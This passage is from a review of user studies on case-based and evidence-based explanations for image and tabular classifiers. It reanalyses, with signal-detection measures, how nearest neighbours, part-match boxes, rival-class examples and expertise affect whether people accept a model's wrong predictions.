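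Sensitivity (d′) and the response criterion (*c*) help distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to reject predictions. All values below are calculated from published rates, and the researchers did not report them.

### Marking the parts that match

In their 2022 bird study, Nguyen and colleagues compared plain nearest neighbours with the displays of two classifiers that match parts of images. Both start with the 50 training images closest to the new photograph as a whole. They divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and look for patches that correspond, such as those showing each bird's beak.

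The first classifier, EMD-Corr, compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other and finds the smallest total change needed to turn one set into the other. The second, CHM-Corr, uses a separate network to find the counterpart of each patch, then measures how similar the two are. Both keep only the five strongest pairs of patches for each training image and use them to re-rank the 50 images. They then predict the most common species among the top 20.

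The user sees up to five of the winning species' images, as with plain neighbours, but each image has boxes around its five matched patches. To test the effect of the boxes, the researchers showed two more groups the same kind of neighbours without them. Everyone also saw the predicted species' name, the model's confidence and, before each question, six pictures of that species. Each person judged 30 photographs.

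The table gives the results for birds. Some of the acceptance rates are not published directly, but they can be calculated from each group's overall accuracy and overall acceptance rate because half of the predictions were wrong.

| Display | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
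| EMD-Corr without boxes | 92.9% | 64.6% | 1.09 | −0.92 |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 84.9% | 49.7% | 1.04 | −0.51 |
| CHM-Corr without boxes | 92.7% | 61.2% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

With both classifiers, the boxes lowered acceptance of wrong predictions by about 15 percentage points and acceptance of correct predictions by seven or eight points, and d′ hardly changed. So people who saw the boxes rejected more errors because they rejected more predictions overall.

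Accuracy still rose significantly with the boxes, from 65.7% to 69.7% for CHM-Corr. People without boxes said yes so often that any extra scepticism helped in a test where half the answers should have been no. It would probably not help in ordinary use, where CHM-Corr is right about 83% of the time. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates as in the study, they would be right 80.5% of the time with the boxes and 83.6% without them.

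More scepticism can improve accuracy if people see only the difficult cases. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate decisions would be if the model handled the birds it was confident about and people judged the rest. With CHM-Corr's boxes, the combined decisions would be right 86.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the model alone. With plain neighbours, they would be slightly less accurate than the model alone, at 86.7% compared with 87.4%.

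The researchers suggest two reasons why people who saw boxes rejected more errors. One is that part-matching retrieves more varied images, which gives people more evidence against a wrong prediction. In one example, both kinds of classifier mistook a *Sayornis* flycatcher for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the mistake, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it.

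Most of the reduction came from the boxes rather than from the more varied images given as the first reason. The groups without boxes saw those images too, but they accepted only two to six points fewer wrong predictions than people who saw plain neighbours.

The other suggested reason is that some boxes mark background or other uninformative patches, which makes people doubt the model. This fits the results better. Davoodi and colleagues found that most of a prototype model's matches look poor to people, even though most of its predictions are correct. If the same is true of these classifiers, drawing attention to the matches would give people reasons to reject correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

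The patches that help the classifier may differ from the ones a person would check. CHM-Corr's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5% when it had to use five body parts that bird guides recommend.

Plain neighbours have the highest d′ in the table, even though the researchers describe them as tending to "fool" users. But that value depends heavily on people accepting 96.3% of correct predictions. Had they accepted 94%, d′ would have been 1.12, about the same as for the other displays. The plain-neighbour group also judged a different classifier's predictions, so the table can't show that plain neighbours are better than no explanation. Still, the 33% rejection rate is a poor basis for calling them harmful to people's judgement, because people who saw them accepted more correct predictions than any other group, as well as more wrong ones.

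On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference to accuracy with either classifier. People who saw no explanation were the most accurate group (81.6%), perhaps because they could identify most of the objects themselves, but they also judged different images from the other groups.

### Neighbours from rival species

Five pictures of the predicted species can't show whether another species would have looked just as similar. A natural remedy is to show the other most likely species too. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with "probable-class nearest neighbours", showing the closest training image from each of the five species the model ranked as most likely.

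The same images can help correct the model's predictions. The researchers trained a second network to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely two photographs are to show the same class. They multiplied this number by the original classifier's confidence in each of its ten most likely classes and re-ranked those classes.

In one example, a ResNet-50 gave a lazuli bunting the following probabilities:

| Species | Classifier's confidence | Comparison with nearest neighbour | Product |
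|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 8.6% |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 15.7% |

The classifier alone would have predicted "indigo bunting", but the product ranks the right species first. Re-ranking raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% across all the test photographs of birds.

The true species will usually be among the five that a user sees. The original ResNet-50 ranked the true species first for 85.9% of the photographs and in the top five for 97.5%. When its first choice was wrong, the true species was therefore one of the next four about 82% of the time. Users can reject a wrong prediction without identifying the true species, because they only have to notice that the predicted species isn't clearly the best match.

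Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay volunteers from their own institution. One group of 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and another group of 27 saw one from each of the five most likely species. Each person judged 30 birds, about half of them misclassified.

| Display | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours from the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 0.58 | −1.05 |
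| One neighbour from each of five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 0.82 | −0.43 |

People who saw the rival species accepted 65% of all predictions, compared with 85% in the other group. They rejected 49% of the wrong predictions, compared with 22%, and their overall accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 54.6%. Part of this ten-point gain was due to chance, because people were much worse at judging wrong predictions, and these made up 50% of the predictions judged by the first group but 53% of those judged by the second. If both groups had judged equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, the gain would have been about eight points.

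Most of the extra rejections came from greater scepticism. If people who saw only the predicted species had kept the same d′ but been as sceptical as those who saw rivals, they would have rejected about 45% of the wrong predictions, close to the 49% rejected by the group who saw rivals. The change in d′ accounts for about half of the eight-point gain in accuracy, but it is uncertain. The 95% interval for the rise in d′, based on the published spread between participants, runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so there may have been no improvement. The change in *c* is much too large to be due to chance.

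Even if the real d′ did improve by that much, showing rivals would still lead people to reject more correct predictions in ordinary use. Out of 1,000 predictions by the re-ranked model, about 886 would be correct and 114 wrong. If people answered as they did in the study, showing rivals would help them catch about 31 more errors but make them reject about 99 more correct predictions. This would be worthwhile only if accepting an error were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction. Nguyen and colleagues warn that showing several classes could reduce users' confidence too much, especially when decisions are urgent.

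Besides the pictures, the published screens show the predicted species' name and the model's confidence, as in "Painted Bunting with 10% confidence". According to the appendix, confidence scores for the classes were hidden, but this may refer to the species in the explanation. Someone who saw "10%" had a reason to reject the prediction without looking at any pictures. Both groups had this information, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, but it may have raised both groups' d′.

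It is also unclear which part of the new display made people more sceptical. The display added four rival species, but it also cut the number of pictures of the predicted species from five to one. People might have been just as sceptical if they had seen that one picture alone, or if they had seen it with four species that looked nothing like the bird. A follow-up study could separate these explanations by adding one group that sees only that picture and another that sees it with four randomly chosen species. Neither group in the original study judged predictions without similar images, so the results also don't show whether the new display was better than no explanation.

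People in the 2022 bird study who saw ordinary neighbours accepted wrong predictions 66.8% of the time. The introduction to *PCNN* overstates this rate as 81.5%, which is the acceptance rate for correct and wrong predictions together.

### Typical examples instead of the closest ones

Another option is to show images only from the predicted class but choose them differently. When a classifier mistakes a badly written 9 for a 4, an ordinary neighbour search finds the 4s that look most like a 9. Showing clearer 4s instead would make the mistake easier to see.

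Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, developed a method that chooses more typical examples. They tested it on handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script from southern India that their participants could not be expected to read. The method first works out which regions matter for each numeral:

1. LIME estimates which regions of 1,000 training images mattered to the classifier, and the method keeps the regions that recur.
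2. A second technique, SAGE, checks whether removing each region lowers the classifier's confidence across many images of that numeral.
3. The method groups similar regions and keeps up to seven of them as masks, which cover everything except the region in question.

It also makes a typical image of each numeral by giving every pixel its median value across the training images. It then scores each candidate neighbour *N* against the typical image *P* of the predicted class, using the masks *M*:

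$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert M_i \odot (N - P) \rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the comparison only counts pixels inside the mask. The user sees the three candidates with the lowest scores, which are most like the typical image in the regions that matter.

The new image doesn't appear in this formula. Ford and Keane say in one place that the method ranks every training image in the predicted class, which would mean that everyone sees the same three examples whenever the model predicts that numeral. Elsewhere, they say it re-ranks candidates that an ordinary neighbour search has already found, in which case the new image has some influence. Either way, the method chooses examples that represent the class better but are less similar to the new image. In a test with 100 images, the examples it chose were further from the new image than ordinary neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87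 versus 4.92), but closer to the typical image (4.14 versus 5.55).

Ninety-eight people took part in the user study. Each judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, by looking at the numeral and three neighbours. They rated how correct each prediction was from 1 to 5.

| Neighbours | Rating of correct predictions | Rating of wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 4.35 | 2.83 | 1.52 |
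| Typical | 4.33 | 2.49 | 1.84 |

The typical neighbours probably helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, because the difference between the ratings of the two grew significantly (*p* = 0.003). If people had just become more inclined to reject predictions in general, ratings of correct predictions should have fallen too. Those ratings barely changed, although at 4.33 they had plenty of room to fall.

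People who saw typical neighbours also did better on the other measures. They judged 70% of the predictions correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 65% and 21% for people who saw the closest neighbours. The remaining answers were probably at the midpoint of the scale. Ford and Keane don't report these figures separately for correct and wrong predictions, so d′ can't be calculated. People who saw typical neighbours also answered faster, taking 12.9 seconds per item instead of 15.7.

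Participants did not report noticing the benefit. The two groups rated the explanations as similarly helpful and reported similar trust in the system.

Ford and Keane acknowledge that the method may be less effective on natural images. Kannada numerals are centred on a plain background, so the median of many images still looks like a numeral, but the median of thousands of photographs of a bird species in different poses would be a blur. A simpler version could skip the masks and choose the photographs whose features are closest to the average for the species.

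Two earlier results give some reason to try showing typical photographs instead of close ones. In HIVE, d′ rose when participants also saw example images of the predicted class, but it did not rise in an experiment where people judging dogs also saw the closest neighbours. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of photograph directly. That test would be easy to run on birds, using the same predictions and changing only the choice of neighbours.

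### Displays that people can adjust

A fixed display shows everyone the same pictures, regardless of how much they want to see. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), including HIVE's lead author, Sunnie Kim, added controls to three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, prototypes, and bar charts of named concepts such as "wing". They made mock-ups for 12 bird photographs and interviewed 24 people with different levels of experience in machine learning and birdwatching.

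Each participant tried all three kinds of explanation in four forms. The first was a static display. The second had a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance. The third had overlays that showed the name of the nearest bird part when people pointed at a prototype or heatmap. In the fourth, people could edit the bird, for example by changing a red wing to blue, and watch the explanation and prediction change.

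People preferred overlays to both the static display and the editable bird. Twelve said the slider made explanations less overwhelming, and twelve found the editable bird overwhelming or confusing. The editable bird had six features with two options each, making 64 possible birds. In 61 of the 72 trials with it, people changed one feature at a time and changed it back before trying another. Six people used the edits to clear up something they had misunderstood in a static explanation.

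Panigrahi and colleagues asked participants which parts of the bird were most and least important according to the explanation. The study did not measure whether people could tell correct predictions from wrong ones, so participants' preferences don't show which controls would help people catch errors.

The designs people preferred could even be worse at helping them reject wrong predictions. A slider that hides the less important prototypes might hide the poor matches that should make someone suspicious. The editable bird was less popular, but it was the only version that could show people how easily the prediction changed. If editing one small marking changed the prediction from "blue jay" to another species, the user would learn that the original answer was a close call. No one has tested whether people would use that information to reject wrong predictions.

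### Evidence for and against every answer

All the displays so far, apart from the mock-ups, start with the model's answer and then show images to explain it. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the user to decide, without recommending an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) illustrates this with a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely diagnoses, then lists several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with the evidence for and against each.

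Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), ran a controlled test of the idea with house prices. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. To measure how strongly each fact *x* supported an answer *h*, the researchers used the weight of evidence:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

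Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of the others. Excellent construction is then three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high". A fact equally common in both groups would have a weight of 0, and one rarer among high-priced houses would have a negative weight, which counts against "high".

The 302 participants each judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer. A third group saw the evidence for all three prices, also without the model's answer. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

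| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and evidence about it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Evidence about the model's answer, with the answer hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence about all three answers, with no recommendation | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

Two of the groups never saw the model's answer, so agreement isn't quite the same as acceptance here. With three prices to choose from, someone guessing at random would agree with the model a third of the time, so a *c* of 0 doesn't mean someone was neutral. But the *c* values can still show how the groups differed.

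Hiding the model's answer made people agree with its mistakes about 20 percentage points less often. But they also agreed less often with its correct answers, so hiding the answer alone did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They may have struggled to use the evidence without knowing which price it supported. In written comments from a separate group of 95 people, those who weren't shown the answer often relied on the facts about the house and ignored the evidence.

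When people also saw evidence about the other two prices, they agreed with the model's correct answers much more often than when they saw evidence about only one hidden answer, and they agreed with its mistakes about as often. Their d′ was also higher than that of people who saw an ordinary recommendation. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, based on the published spread between participants, and is the clearest gain in sensitivity among the displays covered here. All three groups took about the same time, 18 minutes.

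Seeing all the evidence also helped people recognise close calls. One participant wrote that the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equal and that either could be right. Someone who saw only the evidence for "medium" couldn't have known this.

Even so, people agreed with 53% of the model's wrong answers. If the evidence points most strongly to a wrong answer, showing all of it can make the mistake more convincing. The right answer for one house in the follow-up study was "high", but the evidence favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high". Every participant who saw that house chose "medium". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and leave it as a problem for future work.

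The experiment doesn't show whether designers need to withhold the recommendation. A fourth group could have seen the model's answer together with the evidence for all three prices, much as people in the *PCNN* study saw a predicted species and its rivals. If that group had done equally well, designers could keep the recommendation. The evidence is also easier to display for house prices than for birds. With three answers and six facts, it all fits on one screen, while a bird classifier with 200 possible answers would have to leave most of them out.

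Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built an image version, described in *Visual Evaluative AI*, as a web application for diagnosing skin lesions. The user uploads a close-up photograph and picks one of seven diagnoses. For each visual feature it finds, the application marks the feature in the photograph, shows five training images with the same feature, and gives a score for how much the feature counts for or against that diagnosis. One version of the application names the features, such as "regular pigmentation", while the other finds its own features and labels them only with numbers.

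The researchers tested the models behind the application but not its effect on people. On 140 photographs, the new models performed about as well as the ordinary classifiers they were based on. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence is accurate, but when a classifier makes a mistake, even its best evidence can be misleading. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) also notes that the image tool had not been tested empirically.

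The house-price result may not apply to this design. People in that experiment could see the evidence for every price, whereas the skin application shows one diagnosis at a time, and the user has to choose where to start. A doctor who suspects melanoma may check the evidence for melanoma, find it convincing and stop without checking the alternatives. That would be the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described. Showing the leading diagnoses side by side would make the alternatives harder to overlook.

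*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) presents another skin cancer prototype, which lets users correct the features the model has found. The model then updates its suggested diagnoses, and the display shows evidence the user has confirmed in a different colour from evidence nobody has checked. Users can also remove a feature from the list of evidence against a diagnosis, or move it to the list in favour. This would let an expert fix a mistake, but it would also let someone who already favours a diagnosis remove the evidence against it. According to the paper, such changes are likely to be rare for skin cancer because there is general agreement on how much each clinical feature should count.

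## Does knowing the subject protect people from accepting wrong predictions?

Knowing the subject helps people notice wrong predictions, but even people who know it well often accept them. In an experiment with handwritten numerals, people spotted 77% of the wrong predictions when they could read the digits, compared with 43% when the digits were in a script they couldn't read. Experienced birders who had identified a bird correctly kept their answer only 29% of the time when an AI then named the wrong species and showed three photographs of that species. Clinicians have also followed wrong advice, though in the one study that separated the effect of the AI's prediction from that of its explanation, the prediction accounted for most of the change in their answers.

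### What someone who knows the subject can check

Most of the participants described so far couldn't check a bird's species themselves. In the 2022 bird study by Nguyen and colleagues, 21 people who saw nearest-neighbour images accepted the label "Western gull" for a California gull, and 12 accepted "American crow" for a fish crow. A birder who knows how the two gulls differ can look for that difference in the photograph, but more pictures of Western gulls are little help to someone who doesn't.

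*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) summarises a theoretical argument that, to detect a model's error, people need a correct idea of what separates the classes, which they can compare with what the explanation shows. This includes knowing which features matter. In interviews for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), participants preferred prototypes to other explanations of bird predictions, but one objected that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet". That participant could ignore a good match between two pairs of feet, which a layperson would probably count as evidence.

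People who know the subject tend to have their own answer before they see an explanation, which gives them a reason to reject a wrong prediction. If researchers record that first answer, they can also measure how often people abandon a correct one.

### The same people with familiar and unfamiliar numerals

In a 2022 experiment, Ford and Keane tested the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material. Each of the 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged 21 classifications of ordinary digits and 21 of Kannada numerals. Nine classifications in each set (43%) were wrong. Every classification came with three nearest neighbours. Before each set, participants saw an average image of every numeral with its label, so they had something to compare the Kannada numerals with.

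They rated how correct each classification was and how helpful the neighbours were, both from 1 to 5.

| | Ordinary digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications identified as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors identified as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of errors | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Time spent on correct classifications | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time spent on errors | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
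| Helpfulness of neighbours for correct classifications | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours for errors | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages seem to leave out ratings at the midpoint of the scale. Ninety-six people judging 12 correct Kannada items should give 1,152 answers, but Ford and Keane count 1,097. If they also left out midpoint ratings for errors, people judged Kannada errors to be correct in 57% of the remaining ratings, compared with 23% for errors on ordinary digits.

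On those figures, d′ was about 3.4 for ordinary digits and 1.1 for Kannada numerals. People who could read the numerals accepted more of the correct classifications and fewer of the wrong ones, so knowledge didn't just make them more suspicious. Most of the displays that led people to reject more errors on birds didn't also lead them to accept more correct classifications.

Ford and Keane use the digit 2 to explain the difference. English readers know that a 2 written with a loop at the bottom is still a 2, but that a closed loop at the top would make it an 8. Someone seeing a Kannada numeral for the first time doesn't know which variations are allowed, and may not be able to learn this from three similar examples.

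People slowed down by almost four seconds when an ordinary digit was misclassified, but by only about two seconds when a Kannada numeral was. Ford and Keane suggest that people may have traded accuracy for speed on the unfamiliar errors. Alternatively, people may slow down when they notice an error, and may have noticed fewer of them in Kannada.

The helpfulness ratings don't reliably show whether the neighbours helped. People gave their highest ratings when the answer was right and easy to check, and Ford and Keane suspect that the ratings mostly reflect how easy the task felt. People missed more than half of the errors on Kannada numerals, yet rated the neighbours shown with those errors well above the midpoint. They also reported no less trust in the system after judging the Kannada numerals than after the ordinary ones.

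Ford and Keane's experiment with the unfamiliar numerals had no control group, unlike the earlier ones with ordinary digits, so it can't support their conclusion that the neighbours did not help people spot errors.

Almost every adult is an expert at reading digits. Few professionals know their subject that well, and they often want help with the cases they find hard.

### Birders who gave up the right answer

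Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 136 people, partly through birding and conservation groups, and used a short bird identification test to sort them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. The experts averaged 84% on the test and the non-experts 39%.

Each person identified 12 birds. They first named the species on their own, then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and answered again. The AI was wrong about six of the birds. Some participants (42 experts and 25 non-experts) saw the three training photographs most similar to the bird, and the rest saw a short text, such as a description of the bird's belly and head.

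Unlike most of the earlier displays, this one could show photographs of any species. All three photographs showed the predicted species for half of the predictions, and at least two showed a different species for the other half. Morrison and colleagues call these "correct" and "incorrect" explanations, but "matching" and "mismatched" are clearer names because a matching explanation can support a wrong prediction. Participants did not see the species' names beside the photographs.

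The key result concerns experts who had identified the bird correctly before the AI gave them a wrong answer. They kept their own answer 57% of the time when the photographs were mismatched, but only 29% of the time when they matched. In other words, three photographs of the wrong species accompanied a change from right to wrong in about seven cases out of ten. (One passage in the paper describes this effect the other way round, but the reported rates and the rest of the discussion agree on this direction.)

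Mismatched photographs had a drawback when the AI was right. Experts whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 16 percentage points less often than with matching photographs, although this difference was not clearly significant (*p* = 0.10). For non-experts, the drop was 26 points (*p* = 0.01).

Morrison and colleagues think that people found three consistent photographs convincing and three inconsistent ones suspicious. That may be part of the explanation but probably isn't all of it, because by the team's count the photographs were inconsistent in only 40% of the cases where a wrong prediction came with mismatched photographs. A birder could also have recognised the species in the photographs. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, and the three most similar photographs all showed Tennessee warblers. A birder who had answered "Tennessee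 warbler" would have had good reason to keep that answer.

The choice of birds may also have caused some of the difference. The team chose ten examples for each combination of right or wrong prediction and matching or mismatched photographs, so the two kinds of explanation came with different birds. If a misidentified bird's three closest matches all belong to the wrong species, it may look a lot like that species. Experts might have been more likely to abandon their answer on those birds even without the photographs.

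Nobody saw the AI's prediction alone, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. Experts may have dropped the right answer because the photographs matched, or kept it because the photographs didn't match. A better test would show the same birds and predictions with matching photographs, with mismatched ones, and with none.

The result still matters for designing case-based explanations. If a display takes neighbours only from the predicted class, users always see photographs that match the prediction. If the search covered every class, users who knew the birds would sometimes spot a wrong prediction, but the photographs would also cast doubt on some correct predictions.

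*Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in medical imaging, with text and visual explanations not based on similar cases. When the AI was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. The explanations helped most when they were correct for correct predictions and incorrect for wrong ones, which is hard to arrange because designers don't know in advance which predictions are wrong.

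The non-experts' results are little evidence of whether people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong, because non-experts seldom had a correct answer to begin with. Among people who saw photographs, non-experts named about 8% of the birds correctly at first and 43% after seeing the AI's advice. If they did equally well at first on the birds the AI got wrong, the whole group had only about a dozen correct answers that its advice could have changed for the worse. Experts improved from 46% to 55%, which was better than the AI's 50%, so they added something to its predictions even though they often dropped correct answers when it was wrong.

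Their starting score of 46% also shows how difficult the task was. Morrison and colleagues point out that birders normally use location and habitat as well as the bird's appearance, and the photographs gave them little information about location or habitat. Someone unsure of their first answer has good reason to take advice, so not every switch to a wrong answer was a failure of judgement.

Some conservation organisations already ask senior biologists to review matches that junior staff have made with an AI's help. Morrison and colleagues suggest that this could catch errors the juniors accept. Their results imply that the reviewer should look at the photograph before seeing the AI's answer, because the same visual explanations may otherwise persuade the reviewer too.

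### Doctors reading chest X-rays

In a randomised study of chest X-ray diagnosis published in *Radiology* in 2024, researchers analysed results from 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the physicians were still in training.

Each physician read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct on six and wrong on two. The advice came with a randomly chosen confidence level between 65% and 94%, so higher confidence did not make the advice more likely to be right. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

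| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

When the AI was wrong, about three quarters of the physicians' diagnoses were wrong too, whichever explanation they saw. The small difference between the group shown boxes and the group shown comparison X-rays could easily be due to chance. If the groups were about the same size, each made roughly 220 diagnoses with wrong advice, so the true difference could be as much as ten percentage points in favour of the comparison X-rays or about five in favour of the boxes.

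These figures don't measure how often physicians accepted wrong advice, because a physician could reject the advice and still make a different mistake. The researchers didn't ask for a diagnosis before showing the AI's, so we can't tell how many of these physicians would have been right alone. The study compares two explanations but doesn't show whether either one helped or harmed, because no group saw the advice without an explanation.

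When the AI was right, physicians did significantly better with boxes than with a comparison X-ray. They also spent less time considering the advice. Boxes led to faster agreement with the AI whether its advice was right or wrong. A comparison X-ray may take longer to use because the physician has to work out which similarities matter. The results don't show that this extra effort helped physicians detect errors.

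Paul Yi, one of the radiologists on the team, warned in RSNA's press release against relying too much on the computer, and said that developers should consider how each form of explanation affects reliance. Radiologists' ratings of how useful the advice was depended more on whether it was correct than other physicians' ratings did. This suggests that knowledge helped them judge the advice, although a radiologist could give wrong advice a low rating and still make the wrong diagnosis.

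### Sonographers with and without prototypes

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the prediction from the explanation. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart:

1. In the first stage, they worked alone.
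2. In the second, they also saw the model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks.
3. In the third, they saw the estimate together with heatmaps and prototypes.

The model was a version of ProtoPNet. The researchers removed its weaker connections so that the four prototypes displayed accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%.

| | Average error in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 |
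| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 |
| Clinicians with the estimate and prototypes | 14.3 |
| Model alone | 9.4 |

Seeing the model's estimate significantly reduced the clinicians' error, by 7.8 days (*p* = 0.008). Adding prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not significant (*p* = 0.6). The clinicians would have been even more accurate if they had copied the model's estimates.

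The test used for that second *p*-value treats the two stages as if different people had taken part. The published individual results allow a more sensitive comparison of each clinician's performance between the stages. The 95% interval for the effect of the prototypes runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so a useful benefit remains possible. But everyone completed the stages in the same order, so part of any improvement could have come from judging the images for a third time.

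Continuous estimates have no clear line between right and wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues checked whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate. They defined overreliance as moving towards the model's estimate when it was further from the truth, and underreliance as failing to move towards it when it was closer.

Clinicians responded appropriately, by this definition, 65.8% of the time with the estimate alone and 69.2% with prototypes, a difference that could be chance. With prototypes, under-reliance was about twice as common as overreliance. But the model was usually more accurate than the clinicians, so they had far fewer chances to follow it wrongly than to ignore it wrongly. The lower rate of overreliance therefore doesn't show that they were good at resisting the model's worse estimates. The under-reliance and overreliance rates are also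 shares of all the images, so they can't be compared with a wrong-acceptance rate.

These participants were also less expert at the task than their jobs suggest. Sonographers normally measure the foetus's head and compare the result with a growth chart. They are not trained to judge age from the look of an image, and Nicolson and colleagues say that no experts in that task exist. Several participants found it hard to relate the prototypes to what they saw. One complained that the heatmaps and boxes often had nothing to do with the test image, and marked the back of the skull at some times and the front at others.

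With the prototypes, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve (correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out such a link. On average, confidence rose slightly but significantly when the prototypes appeared, even though accuracy did not clearly improve.

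Some of these individual changes came from following the model more or less often. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time without prototypes and 98% with them, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. For another clinician, the share fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This second clinician said the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's opinion, so they stopped revealing its predictions. Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, anyone who followed it more often because of the prototypes was likely to improve, whether or not they could tell its good estimates from its bad ones.
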